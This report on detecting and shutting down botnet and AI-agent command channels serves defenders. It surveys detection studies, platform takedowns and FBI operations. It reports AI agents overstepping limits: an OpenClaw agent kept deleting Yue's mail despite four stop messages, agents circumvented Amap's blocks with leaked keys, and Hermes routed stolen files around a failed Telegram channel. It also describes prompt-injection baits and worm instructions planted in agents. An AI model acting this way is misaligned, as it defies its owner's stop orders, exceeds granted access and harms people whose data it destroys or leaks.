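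Burghouwt (2015), in *Detection of Botnet Command and Control Traffic in Enterprise Networks*, reports measurements of how long a computer took to contact Twitter after a mouse click or a press of the reload key. The longest of 600 measurements was 163 milliseconds, so the researchers allowed 200 milliseconds.

A bot may escape detection if it happens to connect just after a click or key press. A survey of 50,000 computer users suggested that a relevant click or key press came about every 2.5 seconds during active use. Windows of 200 milliseconds cover about 8 percent of that time, so a bot connecting at random moments would escape about that often, and less often when the user was idle.

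Burghouwt and colleagues tested the detector for eight hours on one computer with a bot that checked Twitter every 20 seconds. It caught 1,448 of the bot's 1,467 connections, or 98.7 percent. It also flagged 17 of 43 legitimate connections to Twitter, all from open pages refreshing automatically. Burghouwt thought an office could block these automatic refreshes, since employees could still reload a page by hand.

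The test was small, with one bot on one computer, and a bot could evade the detector by waiting for a click before connecting. Burghouwt suggests looking more closely at what the user is doing. For example, a connection to Twitter is still odd if it occurs when someone presses Enter while writing a document and keeps typing. The thesis also extends the idea to other websites by tracing each connection back to a click or to something the computer just downloaded. A connection with no such cause is suspicious unless its destination is on a list of known automatic services.

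### Current advice on Telegram

The security company NVISO recommends checking which program makes the connection. NVISO's *The Detection & Response Chronicles*, from December 2025, reports four attempted intrusions using Telegram since the beginning of October. It provides searches that detect when programs other than common browsers contact Telegram's bot API, which software uses to control bot accounts. Another search covers command-line tools that malware often uses, such as PowerShell. NVISO advises companies to first establish how Telegram is normally used, and to block the bot API wherever nobody needs it for work.

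Leaving out browsers reduces false alarms but also misses malicious traffic that browsers send. NVISO describes a group called Lunar Spider that used a fake "prove you are human" page to infect visitors. Code on the page made visitors' browsers report their clicks to Telegram.

In an office where nobody uses bot accounts, a search of this kind should return very little. But it would always return an OpenClaw or Hermes gateway connected to Telegram, because the search matches any program other than a browser that contacts the bot API.

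### How approved agents multiply false alarms

Like a bot, a legitimate agent checks a chat service all day, runs shell commands and sends files while its owner is away. An agent is useful because it works without anyone at the keyboard, so Burghouwt's detector would flag most of this traffic.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines. Attackers have compromised five, and another 200 run approved agents. A detector catches 95 percent of the compromised machines, but it also raises false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary machines and 60 percent of those running approved agents. These numbers are hypothetical.

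| Machines | Number | Share that set off an alarm | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| With approved agents | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Ordinary | 9,795 | 1% | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 223 |

Only about 2 percent of the alarms are real. The agents more than double the number of alarms to investigate. Without them, there would be about 105, and 4.5 percent would be real. That share is still low because compromised machines are so rare that even a small error rate on uncompromised machines produces far more false alarms than real ones.

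Reducing the detector's false alarms on ordinary machines would no longer help much. If it raised false alarms on only 0.1 percent of them, about 32 percent of alarms would be real in a company without agents, but only about 3.5 percent in a company with 200 agents. Almost all the remaining false alarms there would come from the agents.

The company could ignore alarms from the 200 machines, which would bring the share of alarms that are real back to about 4.6 percent. But an attacker who broke into one of those machines could then use Telegram and run shell commands without setting off an alarm that anyone would read. An agent's machine is also an attractive target because it may hold the keys to several of its owner's accounts.

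### Recognizing an agent in encrypted traffic

Several recent studies have tried to identify agents and models without decrypting their traffic. An agent that summarizes videos exchanges data in a different pattern from one that builds websites, and encryption doesn't fully hide the difference. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, a method that divides the traffic into short, equal time slices and learns each agent's pattern from what remains visible.

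*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that AgentPrint identified agents from their network traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines how often its identifications were correct with how much of each agent's traffic it recognized, and a perfect score is 1. The result may be somewhat optimistic for everyday use, because the researchers used tasks that the agents had suggested as typical for themselves. They did this because arbitrary questions often led to generic exchanges that revealed little about which agent was answering.

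*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a large benchmark in which accuracy in identifying models averaged 97.7 percent, with each model weighted equally. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes tests of this kind on ten open models. It calculates 176 statistics from the size, direction and timing of encrypted data, including bursts and pauses. The researchers gave every model the same prompts to make the comparison fair. An office monitor would have to recognize a model while people sent it varied prompts, which is presumably harder.

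These studies are mostly about privacy and treat whoever watches the traffic as the attacker. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites research by Weiss and colleagues, who inferred the topic of 53 percent of an assistant's responses from encrypted traffic. A company that used such methods to look for bots could therefore learn a good deal about what its employees ask AI assistants.

The larger limitation is that these methods identify an agent or a model but not the person giving it orders. Carbonato's operators installed an unmodified copy of Hermes, so its traffic might look much like that of a copy an employee installed. Recognizing an agent is most useful on a machine that shouldn't have one, such as a database server.

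### Evidence on the machine itself

*Detecting Shadow AI* looks for agents on the computer and combines several signs that are weak evidence on their own. For example, a program might look up the address of an AI company's service and then open a shell. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record such events as they happen, so an investigator can find an agent that ran too briefly for a periodic scan to catch.

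However, software on the computer can't easily monitor activity inside virtual machines or containers, and it can't monitor agents that run entirely in the cloud at all. Carbonato is a difficult case because it runs in a container and reaches its model through the operators' own relay. A rule that triggers on a connection to a well-known AI company could miss it for either reason.

The security company DTEX looked for signs specific to one agent. Its *Hermes AI Agent Detection and the End of Claude’s Dominance* describes tests in which researchers installed Hermes on Windows and macOS computers, then controlled the computers entirely through Telegram. In one test, they had Hermes find sensitive files and send them to a phone. Hermes downloaded a compression program, packed the files, split the archive to fit Telegram's size limit and sent the parts with a password and instructions for reassembling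 them. The tests took between 10 and 35 minutes.

In one run, sending the files through Telegram failed, so Hermes uploaded them to a file-sharing site and sent the link to the phone. A monitor that measured only how much data went to Telegram would have missed the theft.

DTEX found several signs of Hermes on the computers: a gateway that was always running, a setting that started it automatically on macOS, its installation folder and its skill folders. DTEX considers the shell snapshots that accompany each tool call the most reliable single sign. The company sells a product that looks for these signs but gives no error rates. An attacker could probably hide some of the signs by changing the program's code and folder names.

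These signs show only that Hermes is present, so DTEX suggests comparing them with a list of approved users. If a company allows engineers to use Hermes but forbids controlling it from a phone, a gateway on an engineer's computer waiting for messages would show that somebody had broken the rule.

### A decoy that only agents could read

In October 2026, researchers used hidden text to bait agents whose operator they did not know, much as the Honeynet Project had used vulnerable computers to bait bots.

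*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran on Tencent's cloud service between September 28 and October 8. The agents tried more than 2,600 times to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, to answer everyday questions such as which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get around its protections and used access keys that other people had accidentally published.

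The researchers published a preliminary report on October 4, while the agents were still active. A message in one of the online mailboxes where the agents kept their results then suggested to them that some agents knew about the report. The researchers added text to the report that people couldn't see but an agent fetching the page would receive. In it, they offered to look up web data for agents that sent a request. They ran this service with the help of a Claude agent and questioned any agent that wrote to them.

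One agent said it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking how many entrance labels Amap showed for a tourist site. After the researchers helped with that, it told them it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox and reached the internet through a proxy, a server that relays traffic. It refused to list its running programs or network settings, citing security.

Tencent later confirmed part of this. On October 16, it said that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). It said the activity did not come from its own models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. What an agent says about itself still needs checking, because some of these agents called themselves Claude, and Eicher and colleagues think they were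 probably mistaken.

Nobody had broken into the machines that these agents ran on, so the machines were not bots. But the same method could expose an attacker's agent that read the page, and it needs no access to the attacker's network. The hidden text is itself a prompt injection, so it works only on agents that act on text from strangers, and an operator can tell an agent to ignore such offers. The text would also attract legitimate agents, so a reply shows that an agent is there but not that it is doing anything wrong.

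### Combining the evidence

Cooke and colleagues were right that investigators need evidence from several places. For agents, they can also use the gateway's log and a register of the agents a company has approved.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which service a machine contacts, when and how much; covers machines without monitoring software | Doesn't show who gave an order or, usually, what it was |
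| Host logs | Which program connected, what it started, whether anyone was at the keyboard | May miss containers and virtual machines; an intruder with full control can alter them |
| Gateway log | Which account sent a message and which tools the agent then used | Belongs to the attacker if the attacker installed the agent |
| Register of approved agents | Whether the company expects an agent on this machine | Goes out of date; doesn't show whether an approved agent has been captured |

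A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. In the company with 10,000 machines, suppose the register accounts for all 120 alarms from approved agents, and a check of the host logs then dismisses 95 percent of the other false alarms and confirms 95 percent of the real ones. That leaves about 4.9 false alarms and 4.5 real ones, so nearly half are real instead of 2 percent. This assumes that the host check errs independently of the first detector, which is unlikely to be quite true. It also assumes that no approved agent has been captured.

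Suppose a monitor reports that a computer in the accounts department contacted Telegram all night, and the host logs show that a Hermes gateway made the connections. If the register lists no agent for that computer, either an employee installed Hermes without permission or an intruder did. Asking the employee who uses the computer may settle the question. If that employee knows nothing about it, the company should treat the computer as compromised.

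If the register does list the agent, the next place to look is the gateway log. Orders from an unfamiliar account would suggest that someone had got past the allowlist. Orders from the owner's account are harder to judge, because someone else may have been using it. In an example from DTEX, an employee leaves a phone unattended and somebody else uses it to have the agent send out company files. The logs would show orders from the right account to the right agent, so an investigator would have to ask the owner which messages they had sent.

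An order hidden in an email is even harder to trace, because the owner may have made an ordinary request just before the agent did something harmful. The investigator needs to know what the agent read between the request and the harmful act. Without a record of that text, the investigator may see which file the agent sent and where, but not whether the owner or someone else prompted it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies and universities were still developing tools to reconstruct why an agent had misbehaved.

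## How can a command channel on a chat platform be shut down?

An administrator who finds a compromised machine can disconnect it, but the operator still controls the others. To cut off the whole botnet, defenders need help from someone who controls part of the machines' shared channel, such as a chat platform, a hosting company or a court. The effect depends largely on what the malware does when it gets no response.

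### Closing IRC channels and servers

The people who run an IRC network can close a channel without a court order because they decide who may use their servers. Dittrich and Dietrich wrote in 2007 that this worked well against typical botnets on standard networks, but they gave no success rate. They also described an older kind of flooding network, from 1999 and 2000, in which each bot carried a short list of controlling servers, often three. In the best case, defenders could start from one captured bot, identify several hundred machines, and take down the whole network within hours. A bot that lost every server on its list was useless to the attacker unless the attacker had left another way into the machine.

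Botnet operators got around channel closures by moving their bots. They could order the bots to another channel or server, or point the bots' domain name at a different machine. Closing channels also worked less well against private servers on hacked machines, because the defender had to persuade whoever was responsible for the machine to disconnect it. That person might be in another country, have little technical help or be a friend of the operator.

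### Suspending accounts on Slack and GitHub

Platforms can suspend an account quickly because the user has agreed to their terms of service. Trend Micro's *New SLUB Backdoor Uses GitHub, Communicates via Slack* describes a 2019 case in which an attacker opened a GitHub account and a Slack workspace on February 19 and 20. The first victims appeared on February 27. SLUB read its commands from a text file on GitHub and posted the results in a private Slack channel.

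After Trend Micro reported the SLUB backdoor, Slack shut down the attackers' workspace for violating its terms. GitHub disabled their account, according to BleepingComputer's *New SLUB Backdoor Uses Slack, GitHub as Communication Channels*. Trend Micro says this cut the attackers off from their malware.

The victims' computers still had SLUB on them. SLUB had a command to delete itself, and GitHub could technically have put that command in the file before closing the account. But running a command on the victims' computers is a much bigger step than removing a file from GitHub's own servers, and the terms of service can't justify it because the victims never agreed to them.

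The attackers soon came back. Cyware's *SLUB Gets Rid of GitHub, Intensifies Slack Use* (2019) lists a Trend Micro report from that July on a version that no longer used GitHub. The next version used Mattermost, a chat program similar to Slack that anyone can run on their own server. According to Trend Micro's *Operation Earth Kitsune*, the attackers set up their server on March 10, 2020. Mattermost's developers condemned the misuse but could not shut the server down because they did not host it. However, the attackers could no longer hide their traffic among other connections to Slack, and Trend Micro was still able to read the server's channels, screenshots and list of 15 users.

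### How much platforms remove

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues measured how platforms respond to reports like Trend Micro's. They analyzed 10,000 malware samples and found 893 that used a web service, such as Google Drive or Discord, to fetch orders, store stolen data or download more malware. They then reported 129 files, posts and other items that were still online.

The platforms had removed 65 of these, or half, when Yao and colleagues wrote their paper, and 103, or 80 percent, by the time they presented it at a conference in August 2023. The four services with the most reports differed widely.

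| Platform | Items reported | Removed when the paper was written | Removed by the conference | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 42 | 11 | 31 | 138 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 16 | 103 days |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 19 | 2 days |
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 13 | 1 day |

Telegram removed both items reported to it, in an average of 14 days. A bot that checks for commands every five minutes would check about 4,000 times in 14 days and nearly 40,000 times in 138 days.

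These reports probably got better treatment than most, because the researchers had an automated tool that worked out how the malware used each item, so they could tell the platform exactly what to look for. Google's reporting form had no place to submit such evidence, though.

Platforms also can't act on a report until someone makes one. The items had been online for an average of 253 days before anyone submitted the matching malware to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. That average is likely too high for malware in general because it covers only items that were still online, and platforms may have found and removed others much sooner.

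Investigators can save time by checking what else an account has posted. Yao and colleagues followed one Pastebin post to 76 more under two usernames, and Pastebin removed them all. They also found four cases in which malware had moved to a new account or platform. The operators changed the account name every time, but they kept the file name in the two cases where they switched platforms. Platforms could look for such matches if they shared information about what they remove.

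Suspending accounts would not have affected most malware. In a random sample of 3,000 malicious programs, 2,598 relied on servers that the attackers controlled. To shut down those channels, defenders need a hosting company, a domain registrar or a judge to act.

### Coreflood's stop order

A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that bots connect to instead of the operator's server. Researchers can set one up without going to court if the operator has left a domain name unregistered, as happened with Torpig. They normally need legal authority to take over a domain name or server that the operator already holds.

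Coreflood had been stealing bank logins for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers. In April 2011 the US government seized five of its command servers and 29 domain names. The seizure alone would not have protected the victims. Coreflood kept collecting data even when its servers didn't respond, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The government therefore also sued 13 unidentified operators and obtained a restraining order that let it answer the bots. When an infected computer in the United States requested orders, the government's replacement server told Coreflood to stop running.

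This worked because Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check that an order came from its operator, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). Bots that require a signature, as Conficker's did for updates, would reject a stop order even if a judge had authorized it.

The order lasted only until the computer restarted. Coreflood then ran again, contacted the replacement server and received another stop order.

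The US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily contacts from infected computers in the United States fell by nearly 90 percent between April 13 and April 22. Contacts from other countries, where the government sent no stop orders, fell by more than 75 percent, so most of the decline probably had causes other than those orders. The operators could no longer update Coreflood to evade antivirus programs, so those programs became able to detect it, and the FBI was helping internet providers warn their customers.

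The memorandum acknowledges that contacts are also an imperfect measure of the number of infected computers, because one computer may restart several times a day while another stays off. April 22 was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off.

The stop order's main benefit was to give victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and repair the damage without rushing to stop data theft.

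The FBI asked for written consent before removing Coreflood from a computer. Neumiller (2011), in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller*, told the court that the FBI had infected computers to test the uninstall order, and that the order did not affect users' files. By June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall orders to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011).

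The FBI then wanted to turn off the replacement server, which took a lot of work to monitor. Any remaining copies of Coreflood would start running again, but they would try to reach domain names the government held.

### Qakbot's uninstaller

In 2023 the FBI removed the Qakbot botnet's malware from infected computers without asking each owner first. Qakbot gave other criminals a way to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The US Department of Justice (2023) told a court that Qakbot had infected about 700,000 computers, including 200,000 in the United States.

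The legal basis was a search warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. This rule lets one judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI didn't need a separate warrant in each.

Qakbot encrypted its orders, but the FBI had gained access to its operators' computers and knew the keys. Some infected computers relayed messages between the others and the operators' servers, and the FBI planned to use these relays:

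1. The FBI orders each relay to install a replacement for the part of Qakbot that passes on messages. The replacement uses a new key, which locks the operators out.
2. It orders the relays to connect to an FBI server instead of the operators' servers.
3. The other infected computers contact the relays every one to four minutes, as usual, and now reach the FBI.
4. The FBI's server tells them to download a program that disconnects them from the botnet.

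The FBI tested both of its programs extensively and reviewed their source code. The server recorded the computers' internet addresses so that the FBI could notify the owners. It did not record the contents of files or messages. The government asked to delay notification for up to 30 days after the operation because an early warning would probably have reached the operators too.

The uninstaller did not remove other malware that Qakbot had already installed, such as ransomware or password stealers. A computer could therefore be free of Qakbot but still under another criminal's control. The figure of 700,000 counts the computers the FBI had identified, so we can't tell from it how many the FBI cleaned.

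### Arrests

In 2025, US prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, of Moscow, with leading the Qakbot group. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, he and his partners continued without a botnet after the takedown, allegedly flooding companies with spam and then tricking employees into giving them access to company systems, as recently as January 2025. An indictment has little immediate effect on someone American police can't reach. The FBI also seized cryptocurrency, worth more than $24 million when prosecutors announced the charges, and losing it may have hurt the group more than the charges did.

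An arrest also doesn't switch off the bots. The arrest of Agobot's author in 2004 changed little because so many others had the code. In 2017, the United States combined criminal charges against Peter Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet, with a sinkhole that redirected the bots to replacement servers. The US District Court's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* relied on laws that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception of communications. The Department of Justice also asked for permission to record which addresses contacted the replacement servers.

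### Why operators return

A takedown usually leaves the malware in place, so an operator needs only one working route to regain control. HAMMERTOSS had a new Twitter account name for each day, and Torpig's operators got their bots back through Mebroot, which had its own command channel.

Removing accounts is much less effective when bots have backup routes. Suppose a bot can take orders from accounts on three platforms, and each platform has an 80 percent chance of removing its account, about the final rate in the study by Yao and colleagues. If the platforms act independently, the chance of all three accounts being removed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. Even then, the operator may have time to direct the bots to a new account before the last one is removed. Defenders do better if they find every route first and close them all together, though victims remain exposed in the meantime.

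Operators can also set up new accounts and servers faster than they used to. Bandcampro, with an AI agent doing most of the technical work, had a replacement server running in six minutes.

### Orders on a blockchain

Aeternum is a botnet whose orders no platform can delete. Unit 42's *The Permanent Threat*, published in August 2026, explains that the botnet's operators store the orders in smart contracts, which are small programs on the Polygon blockchain. Many independent computers keep copies of this public record. Infected computers read the orders through public servers for looking up blockchain data. One sample of the malware contacted 22 contracts.

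Defenders can't easily replace the orders either. A blockchain accepts changes only in signed transactions, so if a contract takes orders only from its creator, nobody else can add a stop order. Conficker's operators got much the same protection by signing their updates.

Aeternum encrypts some orders so weakly that anyone who knows the contract's address can decrypt them. One order was for every bot to download a file from GitHub.

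The sample Unit 42 studied fetched a malicious file from GitHub, and the file then sent a screenshot and details of the computer to a Telegram chat, using a bot token stored in the file. GitHub could remove the file, and Telegram could close the bot account. The operators could then write a new download address to the blockchain, so defenders would have to keep removing files, but each removal would interrupt the operation.

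Companies can also block the public servers that Aeternum uses to read the Polygon blockchain. This would inconvenience few employees, because most offices have no reason to contact Polygon. An operator who chooses a blockchain to avoid takedowns therefore has traffic that blends into an office network less well than Twitter traffic did in 2009.

### Cutting off an agent that an attacker installed

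An attacker's agent depends on more outside services than an IRC bot did, so defenders have more places to interrupt it. The table applies to an agent like Carbonato's, which takes orders through Telegram and reaches a model over the internet.

| What defenders cut off | Who can do it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's chat account or the agent's bot account | The chat platform | The current task, scheduled jobs and any remote login |
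| Bot token | The platform, or whoever controls the bot account | The same, and the operator can install a new token through a remote login |
| Model API key | The AI company, or the customer it was stolen from | Ordinary scripts and any remote login; the agent too, if it has another model |
| Website that supplies instructions | The hosting company or domain registrar | Instructions the agent has already saved, and orders sent by chat |
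| The machine itself | Its owner, or the company that hosts it | Other compromised machines, and stolen keys used elsewhere |

If Telegram closes the bot account of a server infected with Carbonato, the operators can no longer send orders by chat. The agent may still finish a task it has already started, and scheduled jobs may keep running because the schedule is stored on the server. The operators can then connect directly to the server with the login key they installed and give the agent a new bot account.

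If the AI company disables the key instead, the agent can no longer work out its next step. The worm keeps spreading, though, because its scripts don't need a model. The operators can also probably switch their relay to another AI company. The relay's hosting company could shut down the relay, which would disable every agent that uses it, at least until the operators set up another.

Disconnecting the server is the only step that blocks all of these routes at once. The owner should do this first, then copy the logs and the agent's files before deleting anything, because these records may show what the operators took. Rebuilding the server is safer than removing only Hermes, since Carbonato installs other software and disguises some of it. The owner also needs to close the Docker port before reconnecting, or an infected neighbor could break in again within minutes. Finally, the owner needs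 to use a machine the attacker hasn't touched to replace any stolen passwords and AI keys.

Investigators may prefer to leave the chat account open for a while, because it can help them identify victims and the person giving orders. If Telegram closes it immediately, the operator learns of the investigation and the messages may become harder to recover. But while investigators watch, the agent may be stealing more data. Waiting is easier to justify if they can disconnect the known victims in the meantime.

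### Summer Yue's stop messages

The owner of a legitimate agent has access to everything in the table but can still find the agent hard to stop, as Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, discovered in February 2026.

Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages.

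Willison reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete old mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The screenshot shows the agent planning to delete everything older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep, so "entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration. The reports all rely on Yue's own posts, but these are specific and include the agent's messages.

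Yue thinks compaction caused the failure. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent program replaces earlier parts with a summary. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test inbox, and the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive.

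Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored four messages in a row. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model received them. OpenClaw normally handles the messages in a conversation one at a time, so the four messages may have been waiting for the current task to finish.

### Stop orders that don't depend on the model

A stop message that the model has to read can fail in several ways. It can wait in a queue, as Yue's may have done. The model can misinterpret it, or infer that the owner really wants the task finished. Even if the model stops, a program it has already started may keep running.

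A gateway can avoid the first two problems by checking each message for a fixed stop command before the model sees it. When it finds one, it ends the current task, discards any pending tool calls, and shuts down the programs the agent has started. Here an owner is better off with an IRC bot's rigid command list than with a model that understands free text. The command has to be easy to remember, and a large stop button in the chat would be better, because someone watching their email disappear may not type the command exactly.

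The gateway can also fail to stop the agent, for example if the gateway has frozen or the agent has started a program that the gateway doesn't track. The owner then has to stop the gateway through the operating system or turn off the computer. Scheduled jobs may resume when the gateway restarts, much as Coreflood did, so the owner should disable them before letting the agent back online.

Owners can also revoke the agent's access to the accounts it uses. Yue could perhaps have done this for the mailbox from a phone, through the email provider's security settings. This works even if the gateway doesn't respond, but the owner has to know where the setting is, and access may take a little while to expire.

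Preventing harmful actions is better than relying on a stop order. Yue's requirement for approval was a sentence in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. If the gateway had enforced the requirement, or if the agent had had read-only access to the mailbox, losing the instruction would not have caused any deletions.

### Banning agents from a whole platform

A chat platform could try to stop malicious agents by banning all agents. The platform would not have to tell malicious agents from legitimate ones, but the ban would cut off many more legitimate users than criminals, and the criminals could move to another platform.

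WhatsApp has already banned one kind of AI program, though not to shut down command channels. From January 15, 2026, its business terms barred AI companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through its business service. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, but a shop could still use AI to answer customers' questions. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said the chatbots strained systems it had designed for other uses.

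Competition regulators were concerned that Meta was shutting out rivals to its own assistant, Meta AI, which stayed on WhatsApp. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. In February 2026, the European Commission told Meta it intended to take similar action. A platform that bans agents for security reasons may face the same objection if it offers its own agent.

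The rule was not aimed at personal agents like OpenClaw, which connects to WhatsApp as a linked device on an ordinary account. A ban covering them would be hard to enforce, because the platform would have to distinguish a gateway from a person using WhatsApp on a laptop. It would probably miss attackers who hid their agents, while catching owners who made no effort to hide theirs.

A sudden ban could also make legitimate agents less safe. If a platform disconnects an agent during a task, the agent may keep working while its owner cannot send a stop command from the phone. Platforms could reduce this risk by giving owners notice, or by continuing to deliver stop commands for a short time after the ban. Owners can also keep a second way to reach the gateway.

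Suspending individual accounts does much less collateral harm if the platform examines the evidence and lets people appeal. It is slower, but Discord's average response of two days suggests it doesn't have to take months.

### Sending corrective instructions to captured agents

Suppose a worm like AgentWorm has spread among agents belonging to thousands of owners, and each agent fetches new instructions from the same web page. Defenders who took over the page could post a message telling the agents to delete the worm from their instruction files, much as the FBI sent Qakbot's bots an uninstaller.

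The effect would be much harder to predict. Qakbot's uninstaller was a program, so the FBI could review each of its steps and test it on infected computers. An agent decides how to carry out a written instruction, and the result depends on its model, its permissions and what else is in its context. It might delete the worm, ignore the message, or delete the whole instruction file, including the owner's legitimate rules. Ash, an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, wiped its own email setup when asked to delete a single email.

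Testing a message on a few hundred agents can't rule out harm to many machines. If defenders try it on 300 agents and see no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Qakbot infected 200,000 computers in the United States, and on that many machines a 1 percent rate would mean up to 2,000 damaged installations. To lower that limit to 20, defenders would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, on agents similar to the ones they want to repair. A new model version could make those results out of date.

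The legal position is also unclear. The FBI had written consent to uninstall Coreflood and a warrant for Qakbot, and both operations dealt with malware on the victims' computers. A captured agent may have no malware, only a few sentences that it saved in its memory. A court would have to decide whether those sentences make the computer "damaged" under the rule the FBI used for Qakbot. Private researchers would have a weaker case, since good intentions don't give them the owner's permission.

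Corrective messages also rely on the weakness that let the attacker in, so they work only on agents that still obey text from strangers. An owner who has fixed that problem would see the defenders' message as another attack. Criminals could also copy the wording to impersonate the defenders.

A much simpler option for defenders who control the page is to leave it blank. The worm's text would remain in the agents' files, and any harmful task written into it could still run, but the operator could no longer send new orders. The Torpig researchers did something similar when they answered the bots without giving them anything to do.

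The page's visitor log would also help defenders notify the owners, through their internet providers if necessary. AI companies could look for the worm's text in requests to their models and refuse to act on it, which would protect many agents at once without changing anything on their owners' computers. They would miss agents that run a model locally, and might miss versions of the worm that other models had reworded. Owners would still have to clean the instruction files or install an update to the agent program that does it.
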